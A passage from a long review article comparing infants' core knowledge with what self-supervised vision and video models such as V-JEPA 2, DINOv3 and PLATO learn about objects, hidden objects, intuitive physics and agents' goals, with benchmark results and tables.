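V-JEPA 2 scored 96% on this test after its usual training, but only 37% after training on the children's video. Latent prediction may therefore need more data, or more varied data, than a baby gets.

### Is the concept in the model or in the question?

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". In their view, the architecture, the learning rule and the readouts are innate, while everything the network represents about the world comes from experience. They suggest that evolution could have supplied the readouts as fixed neural circuits, since short procedures take up little room in a genome, although children might also learn them. They think the results challenge theories that infants are born with many concepts.

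However, researchers built much of a concept of an object into the readout by writing a rule that treats an object as whatever moves together when something pushes part of it. SpelkeBench uses nearly the same definition, so the readout extracts from the network almost exactly what the benchmark scores. A defender of innate concepts could say that Aw and colleagues have moved the concept from the network into the readout.

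But the readout contains no information about where any particular mug ends. To separate the two contributions, Aw and colleagues trained smaller networks with different masking and read each one in two ways:

| Patches visible in training | Score from shifting a patch | Score from comparing activity |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | 0.496 | 0.417 |
| 10% of each frame | 0.479 | 0.379 |
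| 55% of each frame | 0.213 | 0.163 |

The network in the last row received as many patches in total as the one in the first row but scored less than half as high with the same readout, so the question alone is not enough to pick out objects. Replacing the question also lowers the score, but by less.

Aw and colleagues conclude that the uneven masking is essential. The middle row suggests that, for finding objects, the essential part is the heavy masking of the second frame, because a network that received 10% of both frames did almost as well as the standard one. Both networks had to work out the second frame from very few of its patches, so each patch had to carry a lot of information about movement. The complete first frame mattered much more for judging depth, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 71.8% without it.

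An earlier version of the method shows more clearly how the question put to the predictor affects which object it picks out. In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), shifting one patch sometimes left it unclear which object the researchers meant, so they had to hold a second patch still to specify it. Suppose a cup stands on a saucer. Pushing the saucer moves the cup too, but lifting the cup leaves the saucer behind. A good predictor should represent both facts, but neither determines whether the cup and saucer are one object or two. People also count them as one when laying the table and as two when drinking.

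The network has learned which patches move together, and the readout groups them into objects. This result still shows more than a probe could, because shifting one patch of the mug changes the network's own prediction for the rest of it. The network may have no single internal variable for the mug, only many connections between its parts.

### Binding in still pictures

Psychologists use "binding" to mean joining the parts and features of a thing into one object. Vision transformers, including the Zero-shot World Model's predictor, divide an image into patches and represent each patch using information from the others. Some cognitive scientists have doubted that these networks could do binding without a special mechanism.

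Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge from a network's activity for two image patches whether both belonged to the same object. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The probes were right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), 84.2% on a network trained to name the contents of pictures, and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. On a masked autoencoder, a masked-pixel model for still pictures, they were right only 76.3% of the time.

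This weakens the case that learning to predict teaches a model to represent objects, because the masked autoencoder is the only one of the four trained purely by prediction. DINOv2 predicts features of hidden patches, but it is also trained to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture, which rewards it for representing whatever the views share.

The masked autoencoder does better on other tests. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that parts of such a network separate figure from background in the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see a triangle that isn't drawn. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a more flexible readout to judge whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. It was right 80.7% of the time with the masked autoencoder (chance is 50%) and at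 most 72.2% of the time with transformers trained on labelled pictures.

Prediction from still pictures may also be a poor test of whether prediction teaches a network to pick out objects. A network can often fill in a missing patch by continuing the texture around it, without representing where the object ends. The Zero-shot World Model also predicts pixels, but it is given only a few patches of the second video frame, so it has to infer which parts of the scene move together.

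To compare the models with people, Adeli and colleagues asked 72 students to make the same judgement about the dots as quickly as they could, using 255 photographs with four arrangements of dots on each. The students were right 90% of the time, and the readout from DINOv3 was right 91.9% of the time. DINOv3 also best predicted how long the students took. Like them, it was affected by the distance between the dots mainly when both were on the same object. None of the nine models predicted reaction times as well as the consistency among the students would have allowed.

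To test whether DINOv2 uses the information about binding, Li and colleagues took the component of each patch's activity that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. The network's training loss rose by about 9%, and a score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the network uses the information, although shuffling any component of similar size might worsen performance somewhat. Li and colleagues say they have not established that binding improves performance on other tasks.

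Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for the source of the information using pictures of two identical blobs, so that colour and shape could not reveal which patches belonged together. In several kinds of transformer, including a masked autoencoder, they found attention heads that respond when an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next. (Attention heads determine which patches draw on which.) Disabling the five most sensitive heads often lowered a probe's accuracy more for whole blobs than for blobs with scrambled patches, so these heads help to create the information that the probe detects. But Tartaglini and Lepori measured the effect on the probe, not on the network's output, so their result does not show that the network uses that information.

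### Networks raised like chicks

Most of these networks trained on far more varied pictures than any newborn has seen. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave networks nearly the same visual surroundings as 35 newborn chicks from an earlier experiment. Each chick spent its first week in a chamber with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks chose between this object and an unfamiliar one across 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. They recognised the familiar object from the new viewpoints too.

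Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual animal around in it to record pictures of what a chick might see. They trained networks with random starting weights on 10,000 of these pictures. They then trained probes to tell the two objects apart and tested each probe on viewpoints left out of its own training. Across five learning methods, accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%.

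Part of this came from the architecture and the probes. Untrained networks scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34. Training helped small networks most, and the best method raised the 10-layer network's score to 88.9%. The probes also used labelled examples, which chicks don't get. In a version without labels, Pandey and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object from the networks' activity. For four of the five networks, the reconstructions were significantly worse for the unfamiliar object, so those networks could in effect tell the two apart.

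Networks that learned to give similar representations to frames close together in time matched the chicks most closely. Most of them recognised the object well or poorly from much the same viewpoints as the chicks did. Even a nearly empty chamber therefore provides enough information for a network to learn to recognise an object without an innate concept of it.

The study provides less evidence about predictive objectives, since the networks that best matched the chicks were not trained to predict missing data. The method closest to pixel prediction, an autoencoder, did not improve when given more pictures. The task was also easier than finding objects in one respect, because a probe can distinguish two things shown one at a time even if the network does not represent where either one ends.

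### Building the objects in

In object-centric architectures, by contrast, engineers give the network a set of "slots", each meant to hold one object. *AXIOM* (2025), a system for learning simple video games, assigns every pixel to a slot with a position, a colour and a shape, and adds slots when the existing ones cannot account for the picture. It predicts how each slot's contents will move by choosing from a shared set of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, taking into account the nearest other object.

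AXIOM learned a range of games within 10,000 steps and did better than popular learning systems that had the same amount of experience but no built-in objects. Core knowledge is supposed to give infants this kind of advantage. AXIOM's designers also know where in the system to find its objects, which nobody knows in advance for a network that has learned its own categories. But the games contain only plain shapes in single colours, which suit slots defined by position and colour. AXIOM might split a child in a red hat and blue trousers across several slots.

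### Long buses and neighbouring sheep

People see the two ends of a bus as parts of one object, and two sheep standing side by side as separate objects. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) used probes like Li and colleagues' to test whether the information in vision transformers groups image patches into the same objects. For large objects in DINOv3, the probability that the probe grouped two patches of the same object fell from 0.74 for close neighbours to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. Across objects of different sizes, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in the smallest objects but only 61.6% in the largest. Some decline is expected because nearby patches look alike, and the amount of decline varied with the type of probe.

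The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. This gap was about twice as large as the one Singal got by simply comparing the patches' features. Li and colleagues noticed something similar in DINOv2 with a picture of three red cars. The middle layers represented the cars as separate objects, but later layers increasingly grouped them together.

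For visible objects, the evidence reaches the second grade of sharing a concept. Probes of several kinds of network can decode which patches belong together, and the Zero-shot World Model's predictions depend on this grouping. The evidence does not establish the third grade, which is having the same boundaries. BabyZWM's score of 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement about outlines, though some of it must come from the difficulty of the test, since even SAM2 scored only 0.622. Better prediction might not remove all of the disagreement. When a mug slides across a sunny table, its shadow slides with it, so an accurate predictor should move both, and the readout could then count the shadow as part of the mug.

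## Do video predictors represent hidden objects and the state that decides what happens next?

The Zero-shot World Model groups the visible patches of an object such as a mug, but this method can't find a ball that has rolled behind a screen. A network might also never learn to track the hidden ball, because the ball affects so few of its predictions. The best-known evidence that video prediction can teach networks to track hidden objects comes from Garrido and colleagues, who tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks of paired clips, one possible and one impossible. IntPhys and GRASP use simulated clips, and InfLevel uses filmed ones. V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, a masked-pixel model, and two multimodal language models, which take in video but answer in text, did only slightly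 better than untrained networks.

These averages hide large differences between physical properties. To measure them, Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks. Training brought a significant gain on these tests:

| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
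| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on constant colour, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are weak evidence, because those tests require a network to remember an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA takes in only three or four seconds at a time. The GRASP tests don't require remembering an earlier clip. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos for V-JEPA to learn them well.

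V-JEPA was nearly perfect on support but not reliably better than an untrained network on solidity. Infants seem to learn these in a different order. Some react to a violation of solidity (a screen passing through a box) at three and a half months, but infants are still refining their rule about support around their first birthday.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned representation is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics, and that core knowledge does not need to be hard-wired. If they are right, even object permanence, which chicks seem to have before any relevant experience, could come from prediction. Their conclusion holds only if a higher error on these clips reflects an expectation about objects, and if that expectation extends beyond very simple scenes.

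### Longer gaps and a child's view

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder benchmark with realistic-looking scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way, and it either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it, so a network can't succeed just by having higher error for one of the two movements.

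People judged 96.4% of the clips correctly. V-JEPA, which scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, fell to 53.75%, and V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5%. The models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. Bordes and colleagues think one notable reason for the low scores is the longer gaps, which demand more short-term memory. Camera movement is unlikely to be the main reason, since both models did slightly better with a moving camera than with a fixed one.

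Another possible reason is that internet video is the wrong kind of experience. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may also need information about the child's own actions and movements. But all three scores are close to chance, so we can't tell from them whether one kind of video is better than another. The recordings also cover only a small part of what the children saw.

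Some multimodal language models have since done much better. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) cites IntPhys 2 scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon on a harder version of the test without paired clips. All the video predictors in its own comparison stayed near 50%. The two language models also learn from text, so their success doesn't show that predicting video is enough.

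### What else raises the error

Even the 98% on the original IntPhys is hard to interpret, because the benchmark's impossible clips consist of parts of possible clips spliced together. *Predicting Sight and Sound* describes a baseline that doesn't model objects, motion or physics, but uses the splice to pick out the impossible clip in nearly all of 6,480 pairs. In scenes with a screen, the splice comes seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything wrong. A network could therefore get a very high score without any expectation about objects, though this doesn't prove that V-JEPA relied on the splice.

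*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) addresses a related problem. An object that teleports violates continuity, but it also moves unlike almost anything in ordinary video, so a network's error might rise only because the movement is unusual. The study therefore used clips altered in ways that preserve the statistics of motion. A mirrored clip of a falling ball is still physically possible, but in an upside-down clip the ball falls upwards, and playing a clip backwards can also make it impossible. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as it should if the model has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it rose only for the mirrored clips.

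The falling-ball experiment by Hristov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. V-JEPA 2's error varied with the ball's path, not with whether that path was physically possible. A fixed error threshold classified about 81% of clips correctly over the opening but only 27% at the solid platform, where it flagged every physically possible landing as a violation. In another test, with a smaller V-JEPA 2, clips made of a single repeated frame had higher average error than the original moving clips. Shifting the hue of a whole clip lowered the error, even though the physics stayed the same.

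Averaging makes such problems harder to notice. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most benchmarks combine a model's error over large areas of the picture and long stretches of time, so a difference in error between two clips may come from somewhere far from the violation. It instead marks where and when the evidence of a violation is visible and measures the error only there.

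### A network that receives its objects ready-made

PLATO, an earlier system from DeepMind, shows that a network can learn physical expectations that survive stricter controls if researchers tell it where the objects are. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how PLATO was given the outline of every object in every frame, with labels matching each object's outlines across frames. One part of the system compresses each object into 16 numbers. Another part has a separate memory for each object and learns to predict all the objects' numbers in the next frame.

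Their impossible clips were also spliced, but at a frame that the possible clips had in common. Every pair of neighbouring frames in an impossible clip therefore appears in a possible one too, and only a model that connects events further apart in time can tell them apart. They compared PLATO with a "flat" network that represents the whole scene with one list of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO has for eight objects:

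| Property | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Constant properties, such as shape | 66% | 49% |

PLATO needed only about 28 hours of video to show clear effects. On two animated versions of the rotating drawbridge that Baillargeon showed to infants, it also had higher error for the impossible event in 97% and 79% of cases, without further training.

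The outlines and labels supply much of what psychologists attribute to core knowledge. The outlines mark where each object ends, and the labels identify the ball coming out from behind a pillar as the one that went in. PLATO also needed training, since an untrained version showed no effect. Piloto and colleagues suggest that representing objects separately steers learning towards rules that carry over to new events. In preliminary work, the flat network came much closer to PLATO when the training videos resembled the tests. PLATO fits the core knowledge account reasonably well, since it starts with objects and learns how they behave.

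### Reading a hidden ball out of V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 has no separate memory for each object, so it isn't obvious what it keeps when one disappears. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, first tried films of magic tricks. The model's error rose and fell with the amount of movement, and not at the moments that human viewers had rated as surprising. This could mean that the model had no expectation for the trick to violate, or that error is a poor way to detect one. They therefore developed a "belief probe", which reads the prediction for the hidden region itself. It works as follows:

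1. Draw a short video of a ball moving along a row, and make two versions of what follows. In one the ball continues, and in the other it vanishes. The versions differ only inside the strip along which the ball would travel.
2. From that moment on, hide the strip from V-JEPA 2's encoder and leave the rest of each frame visible.
3. Let the predictor fill in the hidden strip.
4. Let the encoder process both complete versions, and check which of them the prediction resembles more at the place where the ball should be.

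The predictor never receives the hidden patches, so it can predict a ball there only from what came earlier in the video. Xie and Alanwar repeat the procedure for 60 scenes and report, for every two frames (0.27 seconds), the share of scenes in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. As a control, they run the same test on scenes that never had a ball.

The table shows the results for the middle of three sizes of V-JEPA 2:

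| Test | Just hidden | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Control without a ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ball that stopped before it was hidden | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Moving ball, with 90% of the surroundings also hidden | 100% | 87% | 95% | 90% |

With the surroundings visible, all three model sizes lost the moving ball within 0.3 seconds, regardless of the ball's size on the screen. From about half a second on, they kept a stationary ball in only 13% to 41% of scenes on average, although copying the last visible patches would have kept it in 97% or more.

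The last row of the table is an exception. V-JEPA 2 is trained with only about a tenth of each clip visible, so a test that leaves almost everything visible is unlike its training. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the surroundings too, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but the smallest and largest models still lost it within 0.3 seconds. A predictor may extend the background into the hidden strip when plenty of background is visible, and use earlier frames only when little is. In support of this, showing the ball again in the last four frames hardly changed the prediction for the gap, except right next to those frames.

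"Lost" also depends on where one draws the line. Let ẑ be the prediction for the hidden place, z₁ the encoding of the version with the ball and z₀ the encoding of the version without it. Xie and Alanwar measure

e = (‖ẑ − z₀‖ − ‖ẑ − z₁‖) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖

which is positive if the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For the moving ball, the average of e fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first 0.27 seconds, and this small change took the share of scenes from 92% to 0%. In the control scenes, e was −0.094. The predictor therefore kept a weak trace of the ball for the whole 3.5 seconds, but its output looked more like an empty strip.

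### The encoder has the ball and the predictor leaves it out

A linear probe trained on the encoder's activity detected a visible ball every time, even one only a few pixels across. When a box closed over the ball and carried it away, a probe could still detect from the patches showing the box whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds.

Xie and Alanwar then had the box open again and applied the probe trained on the encoder's output to what the predictor filled in. This probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after the box had been closed for half a second, and in none after longer delays. A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, could distinguish these scenes from scenes with an empty box almost perfectly. So the ball had some effect on the predictor's output, but the output did not represent it in the form that the encoder uses for a ball at that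 place. For a ball in a box, object permanence can therefore be decoded from V-JEPA 2, but the model barely uses it in its predictions.

Even the decodability is less impressive than it may seem. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so the patches that show the closed box can draw on earlier frames in which the ball was visible, without any memory from one clip to the next. The scenes were also simple drawings with rigid boxes. When Xie and Alanwar added coins to films of real hands, the encoder's own information about the coin nearly disappeared once the hand closed, and probe accuracy fell from 75–89% to 56–59%.

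Other kinds of predictor have different limitations. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, kept only the largest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds. Cosmos-Predict1, an Nvidia model, compresses video into tokens and predicts the next one, much as a language model does. Xie and Alanwar measured the probability Cosmos assigned to a ball appearing in the box as it opened. They compared this probability when the ball had been shut inside with the probability when it had left the picture just as the box closed. If the box had stayed still, the probability was higher for the ball shut inside in 97% of scenes after about one second and in 87% after two. If the box had moved, the figures were 53% and 23%.

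The comparison with a ball that left the picture was essential. When the baseline was instead a box that had never had a ball near it, Cosmos seemed to represent the ball in the moving box too, but it had only learned that a scene with a ball in it is likely to show a ball again somewhere.

### Three thousand steps

Xie and Alanwar found that brief training on suitable animations removes the problem with boxes. They left the encoder unchanged and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on simple animations, in many of which a ball enters a box that later opens. After this training, the predictor placed the ball in the moving box in 100% of test scenes, up from at most 5%, for delays of up to 2.9 seconds. It never placed a ball in a box that had not held one. A high score was to be expected because the same program drew the training and test scenes, but the figure was still 85% to 97% with backgrounds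 from real video.

The retrained predictor usually kept its new expectation even when the video contradicted it. In a separate test, it still placed the ball in the hidden strip in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds, even though the final frames showed that the ball was gone. The chicks from the teleporting world also kept their expectation despite what they saw when the screens came down. The retraining method also resembles the "prenatal" phase that Wood and colleagues suggested for AI systems, in which a network would get its first expectations from simple artificial data.

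Training on natural video produced other behaviors. In one run, Xie and Alanwar mostly used masks that hid part of the picture from some moment until the end of the clip. The predictor continued to represent a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but 0.8 seconds after the ball disappeared, it usually placed the ball where it had last been visible (77% of scenes) and seldom where it should have been (18%). In other runs, they used masks that hid the same area in every frame, as in V-JEPA 2's original training. Those predictors continued to represent a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but mostly lost a stationary one. An infant's concept of a persisting object covers both moving and stationary objects, whereas these networks either usually left a moving ball where it was last visible or mostly lost a stationary one.

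The same experiments give more evidence against using IntPhys to measure permanence. Training with boxes raised the middle-sized model's score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on similar animations without the special masks for boxes raised it to 94.3%, and the models trained without those masks did not learn to keep track of a ball in a box. Training on a world where every object jumped to a random place in each frame still raised the score to 88.7%. Only the background persists in that world, so part of the gain must come from getting used to simple computer graphics. A model that had learned to keep track of coins in real hands scored about 30%, well below chance.

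### A box at the edge of a table

Sometimes what happens next depends on a visible detail that is easy to overlook. For example, a box at the edge of a table stays put if slightly less than half of it hangs over the edge and falls if slightly more than half does. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of pictures that differ in one such detail, so that the correct futures are opposite. Half of the pairs are simulated, and the rest are photographs, edited photographs and realistic staged pictures. The tasks include balancing beams, balls that may or may not fit through a gap, and rings thrown at posts.

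Eleven video models generated videos of what would happen next in a picture, given a description of the set-up and the possible outcomes. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, judged which outcome each video showed. The pictures came in pairs with different outcomes, and a video model solved a pair only if it got both pictures right. Guessing would solve 25% of pairs, and always showing the same outcome would solve none. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3%. It solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs, but no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated ones.

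The models did worse than guessing because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures. They did this in 89% of the simulated pairs that the judges could read clearly. If they had assigned the two outcomes at random in the other 11%, they would have solved about 5.5% of the pairs, roughly what the best of them achieved. So even when a model's two videos differed, there is little sign that the position of the box or beam caused the difference.

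In a second test that supports this, Luo and colleagues moved an object in three equal steps, of which only the middle one changed the correct outcome. The video models changed their predictions about equally often at every step. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that changed the correct outcome and on 15% of those that did not.

Poor drawing explains only part of the failure. When Luo and colleagues included the correct outcome in the instructions, the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. The model could usually draw the outcome when told what it was, but usually failed to work it out from the picture alone.

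The pictures contain the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, which answers in text, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs from the pictures alone. On a series of simulated pictures that moved gradually past the tipping point, it was right 74.2% of the time, and most of its errors were close to that point. Its accuracy rose to over 99% when it could write code to measure the pictures. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so nearly all the difficulty lay in measuring the scene.

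These tests are hard for a network trained to produce convincing video. A video of a box falling looks fine whether the box started one centimetre too far out or one centimetre too far in. Clips that start so close to a tipping point must also be rare in the training data, so the training penalty for getting them wrong is small, as it is for the ball behind the screen. But a robot that plans by predicting what will happen next must predict whether a pan of hot soup will tip before putting it down near the edge of a stove.

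### Objective, masks, data and measure

Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's results to latent prediction, since VideoMAEv2 did much worse. Later results suggest the objective matters less. Cosmos learns to predict tokens from which a decoder can rebuild the pixels, and in the comparison by Bordes and colleagues it scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2%. Whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden ball can also depend on further training with much the same objective, so latent prediction neither guarantees nor prevents object permanence.

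How much the choice of mask matters depends on the test. When Garrido and colleagues hid random patches instead of large blocks, V-JEPA's accuracy fell by about 5 points on IntPhys and about 20 points on action recognition. In the belief probe, the choice of mask on natural video helped determine whether a hidden ball froze or kept moving in the predictions. On simple animations, three different kinds of mask all taught the predictor to keep the ball moving for more than a second. Objects in those animations always keep moving when out of sight, so every mask trains the predictor to make the same prediction.

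The training data matter a great deal, but their quantity seems to matter less than how often the right expectation lowers the training loss. V-JEPA did almost no better than chance on IntPhys after training only on short clips of people handling things, and it did best after training on online tutorials. It still scored above 70% on every property when the tutorials were cut from about 15 years of video to 128 hours. The animations with boxes are an extreme case because many of their masks cover the inside of the box just after it opens, so the hidden ball affects a large share of the training loss instead of a tiny one. This is probably why 3,000 steps could teach what over a million hours of ordinary video had not.

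The choice of measure can matter as much as any of these. Xie and Alanwar found that the same V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% on IntPhys with one way of combining its errors and 70.0% with another. Probes also give different results from prediction error. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), probes of V-JEPA 2 got both videos in a closely matched pair right 52% of the time a quarter of the way through the network and 86% of the time at its last layer. *GEOPHYS* (2026) combined measurements from several networks and reached 93.3% on IntPhys 2, though combining networks step by step in this way can also benefit from lucky guesses. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used ordinary probes of single networks and found only 55% to 68% on the same benchmark. Models that generate video did about as well as V-JEPA 2 on that benchmark, so they may contain some physical information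 that their videos don't show.

None of these scores shows that a network has one general understanding of how objects behave. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) looked for such an understanding in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. If the networks ran something like a physics simulator, the activity that represents an object's direction of motion should also help to separate possible from impossible events. The paper found that almost entirely separate parts of the networks' activity represented direction and separated possible from impossible events. Physical information was also easiest to read in the middle layers and harder to read closer to the output. A probe of the middle layers could therefore show that a network keeps track of a child who has crawled behind the sofa, even if its predictions suggest that it doesn't.

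## Do predictive models represent agents as agents?

A ball that rolls behind a sofa stays there until something moves it, but a child who crawls behind the sofa will come out when she wants a biscuit. To predict both well, a model has to treat the child differently from the ball. Researchers have looked for this difference in video models, whose training clips show what people do without stating their goals, and in language models, whose training text often mentions goals and beliefs.

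### Coloured shapes in a grid

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned the infant experiments on goals and efficiency into animations that can also be shown to a network. Each animation shows, from above, a coloured shape moving around a grid that contains other shapes and black barriers. The observer sees eight trips that establish the shape's goal, and then one of two endings. A network is counted as right about a pair of endings if its largest prediction error in any frame is higher for the ending that doesn't fit.

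One task copies Woodward's test with the bear and the ball. The shape goes to the same object eight times, in roughly the same place, and then the two objects swap positions. Other tasks test whether the observer treats a preference as belonging to one agent, and whether it accepts that an agent may go to a less preferred object when barriers block its favourite. Two more test whether the observer expects an agent to fetch a key when nothing is locked, and whether it expects an agent to take the shortest path. A variant of the last task tests whether the observer stops expecting short paths from an agent that has made needless detours.

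In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. In both experiments, infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object and when it took a needless detour, though the first result was only just significant in the larger experiment (p = 0.049). The infants showed no clear expectation on the remaining four tasks, which only the larger experiment included. The displays may partly explain this, since the key, for example, was a tool the infants had never seen or handled. Still, a perfect score on the benchmark requires more than these infants demonstrated.

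Gandhi and colleagues tested several small networks, including one trained to predict the next frame of a video. They trained it on simpler animations from a set of 28,000, none of which had an odd ending. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, tried a video transformer. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, introduced IRENE, a network that receives a list of the things in each frame and predicts the agent's next position. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote the concepts of goal, preference and efficiency into their program by hand. The table gives the percentage of pairs each system got right, where guessing gives 50%:

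| What the observer should expect | Infants | Frame predictor | Video transformer | IRENE | Built-in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer objects, not places | Yes | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one agent | Unclear | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Agents settle for what they can reach | Unclear | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Agents take short paths | Yes | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
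| Inefficient agents may not | Unclear | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Agents use a key only if they need it | Unclear | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The frame predictor learned almost perfectly that agents take short paths, as expected, since nearly every training animation showed this. It did not learn to use an agent's past choices. In about 70% of the preference trials, it predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The training animations showed agents with consistent preferences, but only between objects right next to them, and the network did not generalize this to longer trips. Another early network scored 26% on this task because it had learned that agents prefer places.

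Two of the better scores need caveats. Hein and Diepold found in their error analysis that their transformer tended to exploit peculiarities of the training data. A predictive model would have to work out which things in the scene are agents, but IRENE's input already labels one of the shapes as "agent".

Stojnić and colleagues also compared the early networks' errors with the infants' looking times. A baseline that assigned equal surprise to everything matched the infants better than any of the networks did, but the infants' preferences were small, which makes this weaker evidence against the networks. All of these networks were tiny by current standards and trained only on moving shapes, so we can infer little from their failures about what large predictors can learn.

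### What the built-in concepts consist of

The program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumes that every agent has some probability of choosing each object as its goal, and an efficiency β. For each possible step a from a position s, it calculates Q(s, a), which is minus the cost of reaching the goal that way. The agent then takes the step with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

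where the sum covers all the steps it could take. Suppose one step leads to the goal at a total cost of 4 and the only alternative at a cost of 6. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random. With β = 1, it takes the shorter way 88% of the time, and with β = 3, 99.8% of the time. Watching the agent's paths therefore gives the program an estimate of β, and an agent that keeps making detours gets a low one.

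The program infers preferences in a similar way. If it starts with every preference between two objects equally likely, and an agent then goes to the blue object eight times, it predicts a 90% chance that the agent will choose blue on the ninth trip. For a new agent, it predicts 50%. If barriers surround the blue object, the program excludes that object from the agent's options.

The near-perfect scores show that these few concepts are enough for the benchmark, but not that a network could find them by itself. The program received the position of everything as symbols instead of pixels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with the program because it relied on strong assumptions and a tailored measure.

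One of those assumptions is that β is never negative, which rules out an anti-rational walker who heads for the café she wants to avoid. Under this assumption, the program always infers that agents want what they approach, even though reversing the signs of both β and Q would leave every probability in the formula unchanged.

### Helping, hindering and tug-of-war

More recent tests use richer scenes. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made 500 animations in which two shapes push, carry and fight over discs in a simulated physical world. In one, a large green shape can't get past a barrier, so a smaller red one brings the disc over and then they carry it together. Each shape has one of 36 goals, some of which are to hinder the other shape.

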